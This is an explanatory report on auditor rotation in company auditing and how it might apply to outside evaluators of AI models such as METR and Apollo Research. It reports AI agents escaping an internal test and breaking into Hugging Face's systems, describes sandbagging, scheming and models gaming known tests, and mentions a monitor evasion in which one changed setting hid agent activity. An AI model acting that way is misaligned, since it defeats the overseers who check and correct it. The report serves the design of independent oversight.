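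The Clearing House also argued that a firm may invest less in bank specialists if it knows that it will lose its bank clients on a fixed date. GAO's survey gave this mixed support, since 67 percent of the companies worried that rotation would reduce investment in audit methods and tools, but 64 percent of the audit firms that expected shorter tenures did not expect to invest less. The firms' answer is more persuasive because it went against their interest in opposing the rule.

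Some alternatives raised at the PCAOB's hearings would have changed who benefits from an audit. FM magazine's *US audit firm rotation alternatives emerge in hearings* describes a suggestion by Jack Ciesielski, an investment adviser, that companies buy insurance covering investors' losses from misstated accounts. An insurer that has to pay for errors would want a strict auditor, however long that auditor had served. But insurers would have to price the risk of fraud at each company, which is hard when managers are hiding it.

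### Whether a regulator may impose rotation

Some members of Congress thought the PCAOB should not be considering firm rotation. According to the Journal of Accountancy, subcommittee chairman Scott Garrett said at a House hearing that he was concerned the board was overstepping its mandate. PCAOB chairman James Doty replied that the board had only published a concept release. The PCAOB could not have required rotation on its own, because the SEC has to approve its rules.

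The PCAOB's legal authority to require firm rotation was debatable. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the PCAOB the power to set independence standards, which could include a limit on audit firm tenure. But Congress had considered firm rotation when it wrote the act and asked only for a study, so opponents could argue that Congress had kept the decision for itself.

On 8 July 2013, the House of Representatives voted by 321 to 62 for the Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act, which would have forbidden the PCAOB to require rotation. The House had 234 Republicans at the time, so at least 87 Democrats voted for it. The bill's supporters said rotation would be expensive and unworkable with so few large audit firms. Opponents replied that many companies were too close to the firms meant to hold them to account.

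The Senate never voted on the bill, so it did not become law. The Congressional Budget Office had already noted that the PCAOB had no immediate plans for a rule, and early in 2014 Doty confirmed that the board was no longer working on one. The House vote probably mattered mainly as a warning that Congress would try to overturn any limit.

In June 2017 South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, went ahead with firm rotation without clear authority. It announced that, from 1 April 2023, a firm could audit the same company for no more than ten years. It hoped to make auditors more independent and open the market. SAnews' *Government supports audit firm rotation rule* (2017) reports that the Big Four audited more than 90 percent of the stock market by value. Some companies had kept the same firm for 100 years, and Black-owned firms struggled to win listed clients. The finance minister supported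 the rule but doubted that it would do much for Black-owned firms in the short term.

An association of chartered accountants took the regulator, the IRBA, to court. On 31 May 2023, two months after the rule took effect, the Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside because the law that created the IRBA had not given it the power to make such a rule. The judges did not decide whether rotation improves audits. The IRBA had encouraged companies to change auditors early, so some had probably already paid to do so.

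Legislators passed the European rule themselves, so this problem did not arise there. If the PCAOB had adopted a limit, American courts would probably have had to decide the same question as the South African court.

### Disclosure instead of a limit

The PCAOB eventually settled for requiring auditors to tell investors how long they have served. For financial years ending on or after 15 December 2017, the auditor's report must state the year in which the firm began to serve the company continuously.

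Disclosure costs almost nothing and preserves the auditor's knowledge of the client, but it works only if somebody acts on it. American companies usually ask shareholders to approve the auditor, but the vote is normally advisory, so the audit committee can keep a firm that shareholders reject. Disclosure also does not reduce the fees an auditor could lose by objecting to a client's accounting.

### The SEC's plans in 2026

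The SEC has proposed easing part of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. Companies with a public float (the value of shares that outside investors can trade) below 700 million dollars do not need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. The proposal would raise that threshold to 2 billion and exempt newly listed companies for five years, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). About 1,700 more companies, or 27 percent of the total, would be exempt, and audit firms could lose more than 400 million dollars in fees, about 235,000 per company.

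The proposal concerns opinions on internal controls, not the limits on partners. Congress wrote the five-year maximum for lead partners into the act, so the SEC could not repeal it on its own. The SEC itself set the five years that a partner must then stay away, and could shorten that period more easily.

The proposal still weakens one of the reasons for rejecting firm rotation. In 2003 GAO advised waiting, partly because other reforms, including auditors' reports on internal controls, might bring the same benefits. If the SEC adopts the plan, the 1,700 companies will lose that check but can keep the same audit firm for as long as they want.

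## How outside evaluators of AI models are chosen, paid and reused

Companies that build AI models choose their own outside reviewers, much as listed companies choose their auditors, and often return to the same ones. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually gives outside evaluators online access to it to look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers, whether it could help plan laboratory work and how well it could attack computer systems.

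After testing, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys AI companies, that it reports evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant". A listed company has to publish its auditor's opinion with its accounts, but an AI evaluator's findings may stay private unless the developer publishes them or has agreed to let the evaluator do so.

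### Evaluators who come back

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model seems to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the United States has a similar body. Smaller specialists include SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

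Developers decide which outside evaluators get access. Experts see this as a concern for the evaluators' independence, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

METR and Apollo Research both tested GPT-4o in 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. In 2025 OpenAI again named both among its outside testers around the launch of o3, and METR also evaluated GPT-5 that year. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists work on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI chose both organisations for longer assessments inside the company.

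Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has relied on METR in a similar way. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, and it reviewed several more of the company's risk reports within about a year. SecureBio reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing a chapter of the August 2026 one.

These relationships are all short by the standards of American auditing, where the average large company in GAO's 2003 survey had kept its auditor for 22 years. But an auditor reviews one set of accounts a year, while METR tested at least three generations of OpenAI models in 2024 and 2025. If reviewers become less critical with each repeat visit, as the FDA inspection data suggest, the number of reviews may matter more than the number of years. System cards also don't show which organisations a developer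 turned down, so readers can't tell from them whether a stricter evaluator was dropped.

### From testing models to working inside the developer

Outside evaluators can learn little about how a developer uses its own models by testing them over the internet. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

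In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Outside evaluators, like company auditors, need time to learn where to look.

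The other assessment took place after OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They couldn't query the model involved, about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the rest. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

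In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

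The table shows what had followed by late November.

| Evaluator and host | Announced | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 15 October | Six people, with ongoing access | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 16 November | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their safeguards | Agreed questions, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI authorises |
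| Transluce, a nonprofit, at OpenAI | 13 November | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Tests done after a model's main training |
| METR at OpenAI | 16 November | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire, a company, at OpenAI | 16 November | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

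Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

OpenAI agreed not to withhold evidence from Apollo Research merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But it can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

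The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The terms support his argument, because OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment, while METR has roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams.

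Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to become continuous, with public reports at least quarterly, because developers change their systems so quickly that findings soon go out of date. They acknowledge that long-term proximity could weaken independence and suggest having colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings. The NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants raised the same concern.

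### Payment and business ties

Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fee is unlikely to reach 15 percent of its income, the level at which the accountants' ethics code requires safeguards. But the joint business may be worth far more to Accenture than the fee, just as consulting for an audit client can be worth more to an auditor than the audit fee.

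Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, the refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a possible sale to the company under review could influence a reviewer more than any fee.

The nonprofits depend less on developers' money. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which the nonprofits would use their own funding, and METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that companies gave METR credits for computing time to support its research during early informal pilots.

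Accenture's fee and joint business, and METR's compute credits, are documented. Nobody has shown that these arrangements changed a finding, so the concern that they might have is an inference from what happens in other industries.

### The wish to be invited back

An evaluator that funds its own work can still lose access to a developer's models. In DeAngelo's model of auditing, an auditor's stake in keeping a client is the surplus it expects from future fees. Refusing fees doesn't reduce a nonprofit evaluator's equivalent stake, which is the chance to study unreleased models. Only a few developers can offer that chance, and it helps the nonprofit attract donors and staff.

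Developers have used their control over access to bargain with evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic now has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

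SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. The company under review will therefore decide whether to promote its reviewer after seeing the result. Anthropic may simply want to see whether SecureBio handles sensitive material well, but SecureBio also has a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

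METR's record suggests that moderate criticism does not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. METR complained that it had little time to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, but OpenAI used it again for GPT-5. It exposed flaws in Anthropic's monitors and got a permanent team there seven months later. In October it questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. None of these cases shows what would happen if METR concluded that a developer should not release a profitable model.

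Developers can also limit access by controlling what their staff say. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, embedded evaluators will learn less from interviewing staff.

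### A small world of experts

Balesni and Korbak both worked for evaluators before joining OpenAI, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. Such moves can help, since someone who has worked on both sides knows what to ask for. They can also make an evaluator reluctant to offend a future employer. That effect is an inference, but OpenAI takes the risk seriously enough to include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

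METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as accountants. That is hard to judge without knowing who is close to whom, but relationships of this kind create a familiarity threat under the accountants' code. METR's disclosure lets readers take the ties into account but does not remove them.

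Nobody excludes all evaluators with connections to developers, mainly because few other people have the skills. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on people with prior ties to developers impractical and undesirable. Few organisations can do the work either, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company unhappy with a Big Four auditor has three others to consider, while a developer that wanted to replace METR's entire team might struggle to find an equally able one.

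### Judging a model against the last one

Evaluators often ask whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions of Sol. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that when METR returned to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew on evidence from its earlier review, including five passages that the public version leaves out. A new evaluator might not have had those passages.

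Comparisons of this kind reveal trends, but they can hide a gradual decline, as in the earlier example of a bad-debt reserve that managers cut by 8 percent a year. A fixed limit on how often a model may misbehave in tests would catch a decline too small to notice from one model to the next.

Evaluators' comparisons of new models with previous ones are documented, but no evaluator is known to have missed a danger because of them. Changing evaluators would not solve the problem if the new evaluator also used the previous model as its standard.

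### What the rules say about independence

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires large developers of the most capable models to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with its safety requirements (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The first audits are due from 2028. The developer hires the auditor, as in company auditing, and the audit clause does not limit how many years the developer can keep the same one.

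Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. That clause does not limit how many times a developer can appoint the same evaluator.

Evaluators have written stricter terms for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, has set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. Accenture would find it hard to meet the condition on commercial ties. Apollo Research's redaction terms seem compatible with editorial control as long as OpenAI cannot change the conclusions.

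The most detailed proposal on independence comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call for:

- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between evaluators and developers
- standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop for a favourable evaluator
- cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and evaluators
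- urgent work on ways of paying evaluators that make them less dependent on the developer
- a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the evaluators.

Six of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so some evaluators support rules that would constrain them. The list covers money, opinion shopping and job moves, but includes no limit on how long an evaluator may work with one developer.

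Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews. They cite precedents from nuclear power, banking and company auditing, which suggests they found no existing AI rule that requires rotation.

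## Rotating evaluators between successive AI models

Hardly anyone has worked out how rotation would apply to AI evaluators, and the few proposals that bear on it point in different directions.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit and inspection schemes from other fields, including organic food labels and nursing homes. Only two required auditors to rotate, the audit of listed companies and the checking of greenhouse gas reports in California. In both, the company under review picks and pays its auditor. Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, which could decide whether to require rotation, but they did not recommend the rule themselves. They saw strong evidence that familiarity makes reviewers lenient but only mixed evidence that rotation helps. They also noted that an auditor might need a long time just to understand the data behind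 housing advertisements on a large platform.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, but this is hard to combine with their main recommendation that embedded assessments be continuous. Evaluators who stay do not have to set up again each time, and can check whether a fix still works months later. But a continuous assessment never ends, so it has no obvious handover point.

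Brundage and colleagues lean further towards long tenure. They describe four levels of assurance, from a few weeks of outside testing to continuous checks that could catch deliberate deception. At the third level, the lead auditor stays for several years. Someone other than the developer must pay, and an oversight body can inspect the audit, so a long-serving auditor has less financial reason to be lenient. At the fourth, several independently selected teams examine the company, which could provide a fresh look without replacing anyone. They consider neither level feasible yet.

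### The ten-year limit in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already limits how long one kind of technology reviewer can serve. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they meet their legal duties, such as managing the risks their services create.

Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, an organisation cannot audit a provider it has audited for more than ten consecutive years. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot sell the provider related services for 12 months before or after the audit. The detailed rules on EUR-Lex count subcontractors as part of the auditing organisation, which should make it harder for a firm to escape the limit by staying on as a subcontractor.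 Article 37 sets no minimum period before a departing auditor can return, and it does not limit the tenure of individual staff.

Nobody yet knows whether the ten-year limit works. The second round of audits covered 2024/2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, so no auditor will reach the limit until about 2033.

Ten years would also be a very loose limit for AI evaluators. A developer that releases four models a year would release 40 in that time, whereas the rise in recalls at American medical device plants appeared after an investigator's third visit. A useful limit would have to count models or reviews instead of years.

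### Whether the effects found in auditing would carry over

Rotation reduces an auditor's stake in future fees, but a short break would only partly reduce an AI evaluator's stake in future access. In the earlier example, an auditor with no time limit had 20 at stake. An evaluator that works for a year, rests for six months and is sure of returning would still have about 13 at stake when it steps aside. Brundage and colleagues note that the pressure to keep access can remain even if payment does not depend on the findings. Rotation would relieve this pressure only if someone other than the developer decided who came back.

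Gradual change is a better reason to rotate, because evaluators often compare a new model with the previous one. Suppose a model ignores its instructions in 1 percent of test runs, and each new model does so 15 percent more often than the last. An evaluator who investigates only when the rate rises more than 25 percent from one model to the next will never investigate, even though the rate doubles after five releases. An evaluator who skips two models and compares the next with the last one they tested will see a 52 percent rise.

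The wider gap also makes the change easier to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 runs, a rise from 100 failures to 115 could easily be luck, but a rise from 100 to 152 almost certainly is not. This benefit disappears if the returning evaluator uses its predecessor's latest result as the baseline, because it will then see only a 15 percent rise.

The prospect of a successor might influence AI evaluators more than company auditors, because the successor would arrive sooner. An expected loss of 15 is worth about 7.7 today if it is seven years away, but 13.6 if it is one year away. A successor can also rerun its predecessor's tests on the same model, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat remeasured the same chimneys. To do so, it needs the tests, the original settings and the old model, which the developer would have to keep available.

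Even then, a different result might not prove that the predecessor was careless. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as testing expands from a single model to a system or a group of agents. An evaluator's opinion that a risk is low would be even harder to disprove. A mistake also mostly hurts the evaluator's reputation, since AI evaluators have no accreditation to lose, though Brundage and colleagues want to change that.

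How much a new evaluator has to learn depends on the kind of work. An evaluator that tests a model over the internet needs to know little about the developer, so it is easy to replace. An embedded evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems fit together, as METR did when it found the flaw in Anthropic's monitors. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects a six-person team inside a developer to spend most of its capacity "just keeping up", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If he is right, a new team would have little time left for its own tests.

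AI developers change their systems so often that what an embedded evaluator learns goes out of date quickly. A company auditor's knowledge of a warehouse may last for years, so keeping an evaluator for several models is probably worth less than keeping an auditor for the same number of audits.

### When the developer or the model adapts to the tests

Restaurants seem to learn what their usual inspector checks, and AI developers could do something similar without meaning to. If an evaluator's questions end up in the next model's training data, that model may score well on those questions without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues call this overfitting to known evaluation sets. They also warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test to avoid triggering safety restrictions.

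Under one proposal, developers would promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. The proposal also includes hiding marked data in the tests, so that evaluators can later check whether a model has trained on them. These measures cost less than rotation, but the promise is hard to enforce, and the marked data can reveal training on the tests only after it has happened.

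Rotating evaluators helps because a new organisation brings tests the developer has not seen. An evaluator could also write new tests while it is rotated off. But if every test is new, nobody can compare this year's model with last year's, so evaluators would need to keep some questions fixed and secret and replace the rest. Rotation achieves little if all the evaluators use the same public tests.

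### A schedule for three organisations

Suppose a developer releases four models a year and two of three organisations, A, B and C, test each one. After every second model, the organisation not currently testing replaces one of the two that are. Each incoming organisation also retests the previous model.

| Models | Newcomer | Staying on | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 and 4 | B | A | C |
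| 5 and 6 | C | B | A |
| 7 and 8 | A | C | B |

Each organisation tests four models in a row over a year, then rests for two years. When a new organisation joins, the other evaluator has already tested the last two models and can explain what has changed.

Assigning two evaluators to each of four models a year requires eight evaluations. Two handovers a year add two repeat tests, a 25% increase. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited outside evaluation costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a repeat test costs as much as a new evaluation, the annual cost rises from $2.4–4.8 million to $3–6 million.

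Replacing one of the two evaluators after every model would shorten each organisation's run to two models, which would be safer if evaluators become less critical as quickly as the FDA's investigators seem to. It would also double the number of handovers and repeat tests, which would then add 50% to the work. An evaluation that lasts several months would barely finish before the evaluator had to hand over.

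### If one organisation leaves

The schedule depends on all three organisations staying. One of them might run out of money, sell itself to a developer or take on commercial work that compromises its independence.

If C leaves and the other two keep to their schedules, only A tests models 1 and 2, and only B tests models 5 and 6. Four of every six models get one evaluator instead of two. The handover before model 7 is the worst, because B leaves just as A returns, and nobody who tested models 5 and 6 is there to help A.

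If A and B test every model instead, each does four evaluations a year rather than an average of 2.7, and rotation stops. The developer could recruit a fourth organisation, but it would have to learn the work while A or B was due to rest.

This would be worse if several developers used the same three organisations. With four such developers, each organisation would do about 13 evaluations a year, including repeats, and one departure would disrupt all four schedules. The field already relies heavily on a few evaluators. METR is now also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far with Anthropic's highest level of access.

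An organisation that moves between competitors also carries confidential knowledge. Brundage and colleagues mention this concern about shared auditors, and the risk would grow if evaluators had to move on a schedule. Embedded evaluators would pose a greater risk than outside testers because they see much more.

### Cheaper ways to get a fresh look

The table compares rotating whole organisations with three other ways to deal with familiarity, using the same developer and its eight evaluations a year.

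| Design | Problem it addresses best | What it leaves in place | Extra evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with overlapping terms | Known tests and reluctance to admit old mistakes | The hope of coming back | 2 |
| New people within one organisation | Closeness to the developer's staff | The organisation's methods and its wish to keep access | None, but more staff |
| A second team that has not seen earlier conclusions | Judgments anchored on past results | Pressure on the first team, unless someone compares the results | 1, if it covers one model in four |
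| Thresholds fixed in advance | Slow decline from model to model | Problems nobody thought to measure | None |

An organisation can rotate its staff without losing its accumulated knowledge. Suppose METR keeps six people at Anthropic and replaces two of them every four months. Everyone would leave after a year, and four of the six would always have been there for at least four months. If each person then worked elsewhere for eight months before returning, METR would need ten qualified people to fill the six places. Anthropic has compared METR's role with that of resident bank inspectors, and Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff.

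The evidence on inspectors favours rotating individual evaluators over changing the organisation, but rotating individuals would not change METR's own wish to keep working with Anthropic.

A second team could work from the same access and write its conclusions before reading the first team's. Brundage et al. suggest that a future oversight body could check audit quality this way. In the review by colleagues that Charnock et al. propose, the reviewers would read the findings first and might accept the reasoning along with them. The oversight body could choose which model to recheck at random after the first team had reported. The first team would then have a reason to be careful with every model, as the Gujarat auditors did once they knew that someone might recheck their readings.

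Thresholds are the cheapest option. In the example of slow decline, a 1.5 percent limit on failures would catch the fourth model no matter who tested it. Evaluators would have to record the limit and the test method before seeing any results, a practice researchers call pre-registration.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will assess four claims at OpenAI that it set out in advance. One is that strong testing does not prompt models to undermine their safeguards. That claim sets no numerical limit, so someone still has to decide whether one such attempt in 10,000 runs disproves it. Even with a limit, a developer may train a model to stay just under it without making the model safer. Someone must also be able to stop the developer from raising the limit when a profitable model exceeds it.

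For tests that evaluators run from outside, fixed thresholds and occasional blind rechecks seem more worthwhile than a full rotation schedule. For embedded work, rotating individual evaluators makes more sense than rotating organisations, because a new organisation has the most to learn there. Both judgments rest on analogy, because nobody has measured how any of these designs affects AI evaluators.

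### How to test rotation

Published evaluation reports give too little information about who did each evaluation, and on what terms, to show whether repeat evaluators find less. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only three gave details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. None of the reports stated what would make its conclusions out of date.

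An experiment could plant the answers. A developer or government institute would prepare models and monitoring systems with known flaws, such as a model trained to ignore instructions in rare circumstances or a monitor that misses one kind of activity. Researchers would then assign evaluators at random to one of three groups:

- evaluators who had reviewed earlier versions of the same system
- newcomers who could read the earlier reports
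- newcomers who could not.

They would count the planted flaws each group found and reported, the false alarms it raised and the hours it worked. If newcomers did better only when they could not read earlier reports, the problem would be anchoring on old conclusions, and a second team that had not seen those reports would be a better remedy than rotation.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If one group found 60 percent of the flaws and another 75 percent, each group would need about 150 chances to find a flaw for researchers to detect the difference reliably. With ten flaws in each review, that is at least 15 reviews per group, or 45 across the three groups, and more if teams differ in skill. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest price, 45 reviews would cost about $13.5 million, though reviews of small, purpose-built systems should be much cheaper.

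An experiment with planted flaws would mainly test whether evaluators notice problems. It would be a weaker test of whether they report them, because evaluators with no real access to lose would have little reason to hide what they found. To study reporting, a group of developers could let an outside body choose the evaluators for a randomly selected half of their models, then compare the published findings with those for the other half.

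The schedule above would also let researchers compare each organisation's findings early in its term with its findings late in its term, instead of comparing strict organisations with lenient ones. For every model, one evaluator is in the first half of its term and the other in the second half, and each organisation takes both positions within 18 months. A panel that did not know who wrote each report would have to judge how serious the findings were, because newcomers may report more harmless problems. Four models a year from one developer would give only a handful of comparisons, so several developers would have to join for any result to be more than suggestive.
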